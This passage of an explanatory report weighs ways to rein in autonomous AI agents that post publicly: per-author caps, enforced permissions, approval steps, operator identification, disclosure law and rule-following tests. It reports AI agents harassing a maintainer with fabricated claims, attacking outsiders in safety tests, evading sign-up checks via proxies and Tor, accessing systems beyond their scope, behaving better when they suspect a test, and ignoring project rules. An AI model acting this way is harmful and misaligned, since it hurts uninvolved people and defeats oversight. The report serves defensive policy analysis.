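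Tindle's statement deserves some weight, because reviewers who dread the queue stop reading it. But GitHub chose the quotations and published them less than two weeks after releasing the cap. None of the three people quoted gives a number, and Koc doesn't describe any effect. Comparing a new count of AutoGPT's open pull requests with the one from May would at least show whether the queue had shrunk.

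There appear to be no before-and-after studies of the cap. As a rough check, the monthly totals in the slop study show no obvious change after the cap was introduced in mid-June. Maintainers flagged 342 of the pull requests opened in May, 327 of those opened in June and 335 of those opened in July. These totals are not a proper test of the cap, because the study did not record which projects had switched it on, and two projects supplied about 42% of the flagged pull requests.

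The same data suggest a more basic difficulty, which is that a cap on pull requests per author would miss many of the flagged ones. The 1,786 flagged requests came from 1,074 authors, and the median author sent one. A cap works well against authors like the most prolific, who sent 52. But at Click, a Python library for building command-line tools, 256 people sent the 291 flagged requests.

Judging by the study's averages, a lifetime limit of one pull request per person per project would have kept out only about a third of the flagged requests. GitHub's cap is weaker because it limits only how many requests a person has open at once. The estimate leaves out any unflagged requests that the same people had open, so the cap might affect somewhat more of the flagged ones. Still, most of the unwanted work seems to come from many people who each send very little, so a limit per person does not reduce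 it much.

### One post is enough

Volume limits do even less about hostility. MJ Rathbun opened one pull request at matplotlib, so even a limit of one would have allowed it. GitHub's cap does not count comments, such as the one linking to the agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh. A temporary interaction limit could have blocked that comment if matplotlib's maintainers had turned it on in time, but it would also have silenced other newcomers. The maintainers could now archive the pull request and hide the link from the public, but the attack would still be on the agent's own website.

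## The case for restricting the agent before it can publish

MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh appeared on a website that matplotlib's maintainers did not control. Communities generally can't respond to an agent's post until it is public, and then they can only hide it, answer it or block the account. Supporters of earlier limits would build them into the agent's permissions and the software that runs it, so that a hostile draft never leaves the operator's machine.

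The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came to a similar view of its own work after its July test. It wrote in October that test environments must keep models from causing harm whether or not the models behave as expected (AISI, 2026). The same reasoning applies to people who run an agent at home, even though most of them have no security staff, because nobody can be sure in advance how a model will respond to a rejection.

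### Instructions and restrictions

An instruction in a personality file is one more piece of text for the model to read, alongside its goal, its notes and the maintainer's refusal. It influences what the model writes next but doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. A restriction applies later, when the model outputs a command to publish a post. The software checks the command against its rules and blocks it if they don't allow it, even if the model misread its instructions or found a reason to set them aside.

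MJ Rathbun's personality file had a rule against being an asshole, but it also invited the agent to rewrite the file. Curtis, a commenter on The Shamblog, wrote that with only a text like this for protection, "you don't have a firewall; you have a suggestion box". He was promoting his own agent software, which he said would have queued the attack as a draft until the operator approved it, but his distinction between enforced limits and written instructions is still a good one.

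Restrictions can also fail, often because someone set them up wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. An operator can quickly check for such mistakes by asking the agent to post something harmless to a forbidden site and confirming that the attempt fails.

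### What the software can enforce

Most of the proposed measures are simple to describe, and each leaves something open.

| Measure | How it works | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Draft-only credentials | The agent's login can read a site and save drafts; only the operator's login can publish | Drafts that the operator publishes without reading |
| List of permitted sites | The software refuses to connect to any other address | Misuse of a permitted site |
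| Limits per kind of action | For example, two pull requests and five comments a day, and no new accounts | A single hostile post |
| Approval before publishing | The software holds each post until the operator accepts it | Posts that the operator accepts without reading |
| Pause after a rejection | A closed pull request or a block freezes posting for, say, a day | The same post a day later |
| Log | A separate machine records every action | Everything, since a log only helps afterwards |
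| Stop switch | The operator cancels all the agent's logins at once | Whatever is already public |

In the matplotlib case, MJ Rathbun used the same GitHub command-line tool for its pull request, comments and blog, according to The Shamblog. A list of permitted sites would not have stopped the attack, because the agent needed access to GitHub to do its job. Narrower credentials would have worked better. GitHub lets an account holder create an access token, a kind of password with limited powers, that can change the files in one project and do nothing elsewhere. The operator could have given the agent a token for its copies of other people's code and withheld the one for the blog.

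The operator wanted the blog mainly as a progress report, and a private page would have served that purpose just as well.

A pause after a rejection gives people time to calm down. An agent that resumes a day later reads the same notes and may well write the same post, so the pause is useful only if the operator looks at the draft in the meantime. In MJ Rathbun's case, a day's delay would at least have given the operator time to notice the draft.

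A stop switch has to be separate from anything the agent manages. MJ Rathbun managed its own scheduled reminders, so deleting one might not have stopped it for long, whereas cancelling its logins would have. But someone also has to want to use the switch, and MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running for six days after the attack.

Logs are most useful when someone searches them. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, but that search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. The fourth incident happened in January and was not discovered until August. Anthropic then expanded the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. An operator with one agent has far fewer logs to check, but no team to help.

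Default settings vary by product. OpenClaw's default approval step is only a passage of text that the agent may rewrite, whereas the half-hourly wake-up is built into the software. OpenAI can enforce limits on its Dots more firmly because it runs the agent's computer, but its approval step helps forums only if the product treats posting a comment as a sensitive action. Whether comments count as sensitive also matters for Meta's Muse, which can fill out forms in a browser.

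### Why the sandbox protected only the operator

MJ Rathbun's virtual machine was a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It kept the agent away from the operator's personal files but did not restrict the internet connection, which the agent needed for its work on GitHub. The agent published its attack on Shambaugh through that connection, as it would any other post.

The same thing happened in AISI's July test, where agents targeted members of the public over an internet connection that AISI had deliberately switched on. AISI reported that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. According to Constantin, one agent got past GitHub's sign-up checks using a proxy service and Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Restricting the agents to a list of permitted sites could have blocked both the proxy service and Tor.

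AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is building finer network controls. AISI wrote in its report that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

A sandbox may not fully protect the operator either. In April 2026, AISI described sandboxing an OpenClaw agent on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the organisation's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent that knew this and had a public blog could expose its operator, much as TomWikiAssist named the man it said was running it.

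Operators have stronger reasons to limit what an agent can do to them than what it can do to strangers. On the OpenClaw forum that Shi and DiFranzo studied, people discussed permissions, running costs and agents that failed to work. An operator could address all of these sensible concerns and still have an agent that insults volunteers.

### Approving 60 actions a day

Suppose Mara, who used an agent to fix her calendar program, now has one taking 60 actions a day that other people will see, such as comments, pull requests, forum posts and emails. If she spends a minute approving each one, approvals will take her an hour a day, which could easily be more time than the agent saves her.

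She could instead have the software hold only drafts that name a person or follow a refusal. If six drafts a day meet that description and each takes her two minutes to review, she spends 12 minutes a day. The other 54 actions go out without her seeing them.

The agent takes 1,800 actions over 30 days. Suppose six of them are attacks on somebody. Five name their target or follow a refusal, so the narrow rule holds them, and Mara catches them if she reads all 180 held drafts properly. The sixth mocks "whoever wrote this mess" at a project that hasn't refused anything, so the rule doesn't hold it and it is published.

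Requiring her approval for every draft would catch all six, but only if she reads all 1,800 carefully. If she reads half and approves the rest unread, she can expect to catch three. The broad rule beats the narrow one only if she carefully reads more than five in six drafts, for an hour every day. Few people who set up an agent to save time are likely to keep that up.

The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how closely Mara reads. MJ Rathbun's operator is a discouraging real example. By their own account, their supervision consisted of replies of five to ten words. But we can't infer how most people behave from one careless operator, and an approval screen that appeared once or twice a day might have got more of this person's attention.

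The narrow rule would have caught the best-known attacks. MJ Rathbun's post had Shambaugh's name in the title and followed a closed pull request. TomWikiAssist's blog post about its investigators followed a block. In the July test, the agent's messages to the maintainer would have triggered the rule, but its first malicious pull request might have looked like an ordinary code change. An operator would also want to approve every new account, since the agent needed new accounts to invent its supporters.

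Software can easily detect a username or a closed pull request. It is harder to detect a refusal phrased as "we'd rather leave this one for a beginner", or a post that clearly identifies someone without naming them. A second model could judge those cases, though it would make some mistakes.

The approval screen should also show the exact text and where it will appear. An operator who sees only "publish a reflection on gatekeeping in open source" will probably accept it, but might hesitate on seeing the full text, with a stranger's name in the title. Automated reviewers have a related weakness. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident in which Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified. A person who reads only the agent's explanation could make the same error.

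### How far training can be trusted

Restrictions would matter much less if developers could train models to leave people alone. In the most detailed test of this, AISI's replays of the July attack, Järviniemi and colleagues examined whether better information about the target would have stopped Mythos 5.

Agents on long tasks regularly condense their history into a summary and continue from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They also made up to 16 further edits, which indicated or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the responses from GitHub and other sites, so nothing reached a real person.

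With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 either continued the attack or only prepared one in all 25 samples. But after about four edits on average, it said more often than not, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

The researchers next told the model not to attack, in a section added to the summary. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). That is a large improvement, and the same words might have worked better in the main instructions, where operators would normally put them. But the sample is small, and a 12% failure rate would be poor protection. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack across ten separate disputes would be about 72%.

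Other models behaved similarly to a lesser extent. In 11% to 57% of the replays in which a model attacked, depending on the model, it considered at some point that it might harm someone.

AISI also tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges, to see whether they would attack an uninvolved outsider such as an open source maintainer. The models differed enormously:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
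|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last column is some of the best evidence for restricting agents in software. When Mythos 5 held back, it was mostly because technical obstacles stopped it after its training had not. According to its output in one run, the network blocked outgoing email and a captcha, a test meant to keep out bots, stopped it from creating a GitHub account. The column also makes GPT-5.5's zero less reassuring, since a more capable model might have got past the same obstacles.

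Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 in these tests, and Constantin reports that Anthropic also found these models began the July attack far less often in its own replays. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of samples, and the newer models suspected this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently separate better conduct from a better ability to spot tests. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently on a real forum.

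The problem may be growing. Anthropic has reported, for several models, how often awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice in its behavioural audits. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collected the figures, which were 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. An operator would need to know whether this awareness makes a model behave better or worse, and by how much, but cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of either for Mythos 5.2.

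Results also depend on the test. Mythos 5.1 looks almost harmless in AISI's challenges, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports a separate Anthropic assessment in which it took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor. The model improved in both sets of tests, but 30% is far too high for an unsupervised agent with a public account.

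A new model does not always behave better than the last. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's older models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. This result is harder to interpret because GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were made up, and it may have been less careful for that reason.

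All of these tests were security challenges, run with the developers' filters against hacking turned off. Whether a model attacks a maintainer's software to finish such a challenge doesn't reliably predict whether it will insult a maintainer who closes its pull request or write an angry blog post. But the tests do show that a model can recognise, when asked, that its actions would hurt a real person and still carry on, so an operator shouldn't rely on training alone, though it is worth having.

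### What restrictions cannot reach

Many operators want an agent because it works without them. MJ Rathbun's operator was running an experiment in autonomy and would probably have switched off an approval step. Restrictions can still help with careless operators, who tend to leave settings as they are. That is a reason for agent software to require approval by default before an agent posts about a named person.

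Because OpenClaw is open source, its users can read its code and delete any check they dislike. An agent with permission to edit files on its own machine might also delete a check stored there. Limits on credentials are harder to get around because the website enforces them. If a token lacks permission to open pull requests, the website will reject the request, whatever software the operator runs. But the operator can always issue a token with more permissions, and the agent may be able to register a new account.

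MJ Rathbun's operator switched among several companies' models, so one company's model could have researched Shambaugh and another's could have written the post, without either company seeing enough to recognise an attack. This weakens the case for relying on developers' training and monitoring, especially when rates of bad behaviour vary as widely as they did in AISI's tests. It weakens the case for limits in the agent software much less, because those limits apply whichever model is running.

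These restrictions don't stop an operator who wants the attack. If MJ Rathbun's operator did direct or approve the post, an approval screen would have added only a click and a record that the operator had seen the text. The operator could not later have claimed not to have read it, but the operator would have held the record, and nobody knew who the operator was.

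## The case for tying every agent to an identifiable operator

Scott Shambaugh argued on The Shamblog that people mostly stay honest in public because others know who they are and can hold a lie against them. His example was Ars Technica, which had just published the invented quotations. Its reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to blame. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous, so readers could not connect the agent with anyone who had a reputation to lose. An operator can also edit an agent, copy it or restart it under another name.

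Shambaugh therefore called for rules on identifying agents, tracing them to their owners and holding operators liable, and said platforms should have to enforce these rules. He thought developers' safety measures would not be enough, since many people already run downloaded models on their own computers.

An operator can cancel an agent's logins or switch it off, so the agent MJ Rathbun was wrong to say that an operator can do little "beyond adding a system prompt note". It made this claim in a comment that Shambaugh reprinted, where it disputed that operators are responsible and contrasted them with bosses, who can retrain or dismiss an employee.

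### What a label can tell people

A label might show readers that a machine is posting, name the operator, or guarantee that somebody can reach the operator and, if necessary, sue them. Platforms can provide any of these without the others.

Suppose Mara's agent posts on a gardening forum. If its badge reads only "automated", members know they are not talking to a person, but they don't know whom to complain to. If the badge also reads "run by mara_k", members can write to her, and moderators can ban her along with the agent. A member who wanted to take her to court would still need her legal name and address, which the forum might hold privately or not have at all.

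The information missing in the matplotlib case was who ran the agent, MJ Rathbun. A machine label would have added nothing, because MJ Rathbun identified itself as an OpenClaw agent from the start.

### Reddit's labels and checks

On March 25, 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a labelling scheme in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two labels, which began to appear on account profiles on March 31. "Developer Platform App" marks software built with Reddit's own tools, and "App" marks other permitted automated accounts. Reddit notified accounts it had already identified as automated and asked developers to register the rest. Unlabelled bots that Reddit detects face restrictions and possible bans, according to Social Media Today.

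Registration gives Reddit a way to contact the developer. Readers learn only that the account is automated.

Reddit may also ask accounts that behave suspiciously, for example by posting too fast, to confirm that a person is behind them, and may restrict those that fail. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reported that the checks would rely on passkeys and Face ID at first. Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood* reported that Huffman's test is whether a human is using Reddit at that moment, whatever tools they use. Someone who has a model write every comment can therefore pass, though each community can set its own rules on AI-written text.

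The announcement also said that Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day. The scheme did not cause these removals, which a correction to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes as a long-standing operation.

Reddit has since published figures on spam, but they do not measure whether the labels work. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, reported that Reddit's systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and that users' exposure to spam had fallen 20% in a year. According to 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026), the 20% figure covers January to March, so the period ended just as the labels appeared. It would be more useful to know how many agents have registered, how many accounts Reddit has asked to verify, and how many of those turned out to belong to people, but Reddit does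 not appear to have released these figures.

The last of these figures matters because mistakes harm human users. In the discussion that PPC Land summarises, one woman said she had lost an Instagram account after being wrongly flagged as a bot, and that sending in videos of herself had not got it back. Reddit also planned to use comments that call out suspected bots as evidence, which would let a hostile group trigger checks on someone whose views it dislikes. A moderator who runs a small script for routine tasks could get an App label despite writing every comment personally. To avoid this, Reddit encourages people to keep automation in a separate account.

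### Approval before the first edit

English Wikipedia's editors designed a stricter system for conventional bots. As of May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy required approval for each task. The operator files a request that describes exactly what the bot will do, and other editors comment on it. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a set of technically experienced editors, then usually allows a short supervised trial before the group accepts or declines the task. A completely new task normally needs a new request, and any administrator can block an unapproved bot on sight.

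An approved bot on Wikipedia edits from its own account, whose name should make the automation obvious. Its user page must prominently identify the operator's account, and the operator has to repair any damage the bot causes. Editors can easily find the operator and question or block them, usually without learning their legal name, because most Wikipedia accounts use a pseudonym.

Two of the policy's other rules would have changed the TomWikiAssist dispute. Under the first, operators should not use a bot's account to answer messages about the bot. If Bryan Jacobs had followed that rule, editors would have discussed the block with him instead of with his agent. Under the second, unsupervised bots may not normally make changes that require human judgement, including spelling corrections, so an agent that writes whole articles would have had little chance of approval.

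TomWikiAssist admitted that it had not applied. International Business Times' *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that the agent defended this as a plausible interpretation of the rules.

Prior approval suits a bot that does one predictable job, such as renaming categories. It is much harder to apply to an agent that chooses its own tasks each day, because the operator cannot tell the group in advance what the agent will do. In practice, the system excludes most general-purpose agents, which many editors would probably welcome.

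### GitHub, X and Bluesky

GitHub's terms of service require a human to create each account. A person may set up a "machine account" for automated tasks if they accept the terms, give a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account does. Under these terms, every agent on GitHub should already have a responsible human. But GitHub does not tell other users who that person is, and a machine account can look like anyone else's. GitHub's bot badge is for apps that developers register through a separate system.

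X's developer policy goes further by requiring operators of bots that use X's programming interface to say what the account is and who is responsible for it. X's "Automated by" label links the bot to the account that manages it. An agent that opens X in an ordinary browser bypasses the programming interface, so X would have to detect it some other way.

Bluesky, a smaller social network, also restricts unsolicited contact. According to its developer documentation, a bot should reply to, like or repost only people who have tagged it, and Bluesky may take down bots that do otherwise. This would rule out an agent that starts arguments with strangers, though it does not identify the agent's operator.

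| Scheme | Do readers learn that it is a machine? | Do readers learn who runs it? | Who can reach the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's App label | Yes | No | Reddit, if the developer registered |
| Wikipedia's bot approval | Yes | A username | Any editor |
| GitHub's machine accounts | Not necessarily | No | GitHub, by email |
| X's automated label | Yes | A username | Other users, through the linked account |
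| Moltbook's claim post | Yes, from the site itself | A social media account | Anyone who can message that account |

None of these schemes gives a stranger the operator's legal name.

### Proving that a person is there

A passkey replaces a password with two linked keys. The user's device keeps one secret, and the website stores the other. To check the user, the website sends a random number. The user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the number with the secret key. The website can then confirm that the signature came from the right device.

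Reddit says a passkey check proves that "a human probably did something", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. One person can hold passkeys for fifty accounts. Some password managers store passkeys, and OpenAI's Dots can sign in to websites with a password manager, so an agent might eventually pass the check without its user.

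World ID, which Reddit is considering, is meant to prove that each holder is a different person. It comes from Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman co-founded. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, turns the pattern into a code and checks that the code hasn't been enrolled before. The person's phone can later give a website a mathematical proof that it holds a valid ID, without showing which one. The website also receives a number that stays the same for that person on that site but differs on other sites. The site can therefore recognise a second account from the same person, but it can't combine its records with another site's.

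A government identity document reveals the most, because the company that checks it learns a legal name. Reddit calls this the "least private" option and plans to use it only where a government requires it, giving the UK and Australia as examples. Reddit says outside companies would check the documents so that it never receives the name.

All of these methods check a user at only one moment. A person can pass the check and then sell the account or give it to an agent a minute later.

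Systems like World ID are also designed to hide who the person is, whereas Shambaugh wants operators to be traceable. Such a system could still provide some of the discipline he wants. If a platform allowed one identity per person, it could ban the operator instead of the agent's latest account, and the operator could not return by registering another account. The platform would not need to know the operator's name, but every ordinary user would have to enrol for the ban to hold.

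### Identifiers for the agents themselves

Other proposals would identify the agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity connects each action to a responsible human, much as banks must know their customers. Thick identity separates one agent from another, so that the law can punish or reward the right one. Thick identity is difficult to establish because an agent can copy itself, and its operator can combine several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's did.

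One proposal is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. The owners would give a managing AI a digital certificate, which it could use to sign contracts, spend the company's money, and pass limited powers to other agents. Actions taken without the certificate would not legally bind the company. Anyone dealing with an A-corp could trace a certified action to the company's owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented harm. The company would also risk losing its money if it broke the law, which would give the AI systems running it a reason to be careful.

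Certificates should work well for contracts, since a bank or supplier can refuse to deal with an agent that has none. They work much less well for insults, because a blog post can damage someone's reputation without having any legal effect, and an agent can publish one without its target's cooperation. The host would have to demand a certificate before accepting the post. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough and want the law to require it.

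### The University of Zurich's experiment

The best-known test of undisclosed AI accounts took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without telling the forum's users or moderators. Some accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor.

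The researchers compared three approaches. In the first, a model responded only to the post. In the second, another model inferred the user's age, gender, politics and other traits from their posting history, and the writing model tailored its argument to them. In the third, the comments came from a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas. Their draft paper reported success rates of about 17% for the untailored comments, 18% for the tailored ones and 9% for those from the trained model, compared with roughly 3% for human commenters. It also reported that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

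The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment in April 2025, and many were furious. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

The results are good evidence that AI comments could pass unnoticed in a forum of attentive readers, even with models from 2024. They are weaker evidence about persuasion, because the human figure includes many quick, low-effort comments and because an invented trauma may persuade people for reasons unrelated to the quality of the argument. The experiment also had no group that saw the same comments with an AI label, so it didn't measure how much a label would have protected anyone.

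Reddit's human checks might not have stopped the r/changemyview experiment either. The researchers said they had reviewed each comment before posting it, so a person was present and could have used a passkey. The subreddit already banned undisclosed AI, and the researchers knowingly broke that rule.

### Telling agent text from human text

If agents don't label themselves, moderators have to recognise them by their writing or behaviour. Studies of Moltbook help here because agents, at least officially, write nearly everything on it. Goyal and colleagues found that emotional words made up 4.3% of the average Moltbook post, compared with 7.6% of the average Reddit post in matching communities. Moltbook posts also contained 77% fewer words associated with anger. The differences were largest on forums where people go to talk about what is troubling them.

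These averages are less informative about a single post. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random Moltbook post would be less emotional than a random Reddit post about 68% of the time, and a random Moltbook comment less emotional than a Reddit one about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A detector that combined many features would do better, but a moderator who relied on emotional flatness alone would wrongly accuse many people.

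Behaviour may be a better clue than writing style to whether an account is an agent. About a third of the Moltbook agents posted in at least two of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of Reddit users. The average agent wrote 14.8 posts and comments in two weeks, compared with 2.3 for the average Reddit user. However, an operator can easily tell an agent to post less and stay in one forum.

Goyal and colleagues had no information about the agents' models, prompts or level of supervision, so they could not separate autonomous agents from those that people were directing. They cite another study that found only a minority of Moltbook's active agents were truly autonomous. Their data also cover only the site's first two weeks. A more basic limit is that agents on Moltbook have no reason to hide what they are, whereas an operator who wants an agent to pass as a person on Reddit would tell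 it to write differently. The flat style is also a poor guide to hostile posts. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh was angry, so a moderator looking for unemotional writing would have missed it.

### Disclosure law

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. People and organisations that use AI to publish text informing the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

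The second duty probably doesn't apply to hobbyists, because the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use. The first duty could apply to the makers of agent software, including open source software, because the Act's open source exemption does not cover Article 50. But the makers could argue that a general-purpose agent is intended to serve its operator, not to talk to strangers on forums. Neither duty requires anyone to name the operator.

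California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity only when the purpose is to deceive them in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote in an election. It covers websites with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States, and people who clearly disclose that they are using a bot are not liable. MJ Rathbun disclosed that it was an AI agent and was neither selling anything nor campaigning, so the law would not have applied. The Zurich researchers hid their use of AI, but the law probably did not cover them either, because no sale or election was involved.

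### Who could be liable for a defamatory post

Defamation law applies regardless of labels. In the United States, a private person usually has to show that someone published a false statement of fact about them, was at least negligent and caused harm. Calling a volunteer insecure is generally an opinion, but the details MJ Rathbun invented about Shambaugh might qualify.

The operator is the most obvious defendant. MJ Rathbun's operator gave the agent a public blog, told it not to ask before responding, and left it running after hearing about the reaction. A court could reasonably call that careless, though very little case law covers agents that publish by themselves.

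A claim against the model's developer would be harder. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court pointed to ChatGPT's warnings about errors, and the journalist who received the false statement had not believed it. Readers of an agent's blog may see no such warning. But when an operator switches among several companies' models, the person suing may not know which model wrote the post. GitHub, as the host, could rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what others publish on them.

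ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent reportedly spent a user's money without permission. That user knew which company made the agent, but someone attacked by an unknown agent first has to find out whose it is. This is one reason Kolt (2026) discusses the visibility of agents alongside liability for them.

In the United States, victims can already sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order GitHub to hand over account records. Courts normally consider the strength of the claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker. The records might identify a careless operator, but they may be worthless if the operator used a disposable email address and hid their IP address. A lawsuit is also a slow and expensive response to one blog post. Private registration with the platform would make it much easier to identify the operator.

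### The cost to anonymity

The most serious objection is that the rule would also affect people who have no agents. Even if only operators had to identify themselves, a platform that wants to catch unregistered agents would have to check accounts that turn out to be human. Many people have good reasons to write under a pseudonym, such as hiding from an abusive former partner or a hostile government. Several Reddit users said they would leave if the site made identity checks mandatory, whatever privacy protections it promised.

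Naming operators publicly can also put them in danger. Shambaugh found clues to the location and background of MJ Rathbun's operator, but wrote on The Shamblog that he would not share them because "a witch hunt" would not be productive. His decision suggests that operators can be traceable without being publicly named.

Pseudonymous registration, as with Wikipedia's bots, answers much of this objection. Other users can hold the operator's account responsible, and a court can seek the name if the harm is serious. Someone could steal or misuse legal names that a platform keeps on file, so the platform should probably collect no more than a reliable means of contact.

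### Agents that do not register

Labels, like bans, work best on agents that admit what they are, and ForkLog reports that Ilyas Lebleu thought Wikipedia's editors had been lucky with TomWikiAssist. Supporters of registration reply that registration makes enforcement simpler. Once honest agents have labels, moderators who establish that an unlabelled account is an agent can remove it for that reason alone, without arguing over whether its posts were good.

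Agents that post from people's own accounts cause a different problem. If Mara lets an agent answer her forum messages on weekdays and writes her own at weekends, an App label would be wrong for part of the week. Reddit wants her to open a second account, but products such as Dots are useful largely because they work through the accounts people already have. Her case is less of a problem for Shambaugh's argument than it first appears, because other members know whose account the message came from even if they don't know a machine wrote it, and Mara has a reputation there to lose.

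People also pose as agents, as the Tsinghua study of Moltbook suggested. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog suspected that MJ Rathbun's operator had been role-playing and using the agent as cover for their own hostility. A machine label could help someone do this, since readers may blame the software. If the label also identifies the operator, that person answers for the post whether they or the agent wrote it.

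### When an agent names its own operator

TomWikiAssist left Wikipedia's editors with a name for its operator that they could not trust or safely repeat. The Wikipedian pointed out that an agent might even fabricate its operator's identity. An operator with a grudge could tell an agent to name an enemy as its operator, or a model could make up a name.

Platforms can avoid this by accepting a claim about who runs an agent only if the operator confirms it. When Shambaugh was looking for MJ Rathbun's operator, he asked anyone who came forward to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A match would show that the person controlled the agent while letting them stay anonymous. Wikipedia's editors could also ignore any name an agent gives and ask the operator to confirm the connection from the operator's own account. An operator who doesn't want to be found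 won't reply, but editors can then keep the agent blocked without publishing a stranger's name.

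## Whether agents find and follow the rules communities write

An agent willing to follow bans, disclosure duties and registration schemes must first know about them. A person joining a project can read its guidelines or learn the rules from a maintainer's reply. An agent may start with only a copy of the code and its operator's request, so it has to look for the rules and then follow them even when they conflict with the request. Most tests of whether agents do this have used coding agents.

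### Four agents and 106 bugs

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, ran the most direct test of whether agents follow these rules in July. They collected 455 AI rules from 102 open source communities, then chose 106 simple bug reports from 49 repositories with such rules. Each bug report tested one kind of rule. Some projects ban AI contributions, so the agent should refuse. Others require the agent to disclose that AI did the work, to run certain checks on the change, or to leave a step, such as opening the pull request, to a human.

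Each agent was given the repository from before the bug was fixed and asked to fix the bug. It had to save its changes and write a pull request description, but nothing was sent to a real project. The four agents were OpenCode running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The agents first worked without help. In a second set of runs, the researchers used AGENTS.md, a file the agents load when they start, to remind them in one sentence to comply with the repository's AI policy. In a third set, they put the exact rule in that file. Finally, when an agent had broken a rule in an unaided run, they sent it one message that named the rule and asked it to correct its submission. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance rates among the four agents.

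| Rule | Unaided | Reminder | Rule quoted | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse banned work | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose AI use | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run required checks | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Hand a step to a human | 0% | No estimate | No estimate | 0–33% |

The last column also counts runs that complied from the start, so it overstates the message's effect. Among the runs that needed the message, GPT-5.3-Codex corrected its disclosure in 11 of 25, while GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each did so in 18 of 19.

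Agents rarely looked for the rules. They opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 unaided runs (3.5%), excluding repositories where the software loaded the rule automatically. Some may have learned of a disclosure duty anyway, because the researchers had copied each project's pull request template into the description the agent had to complete.

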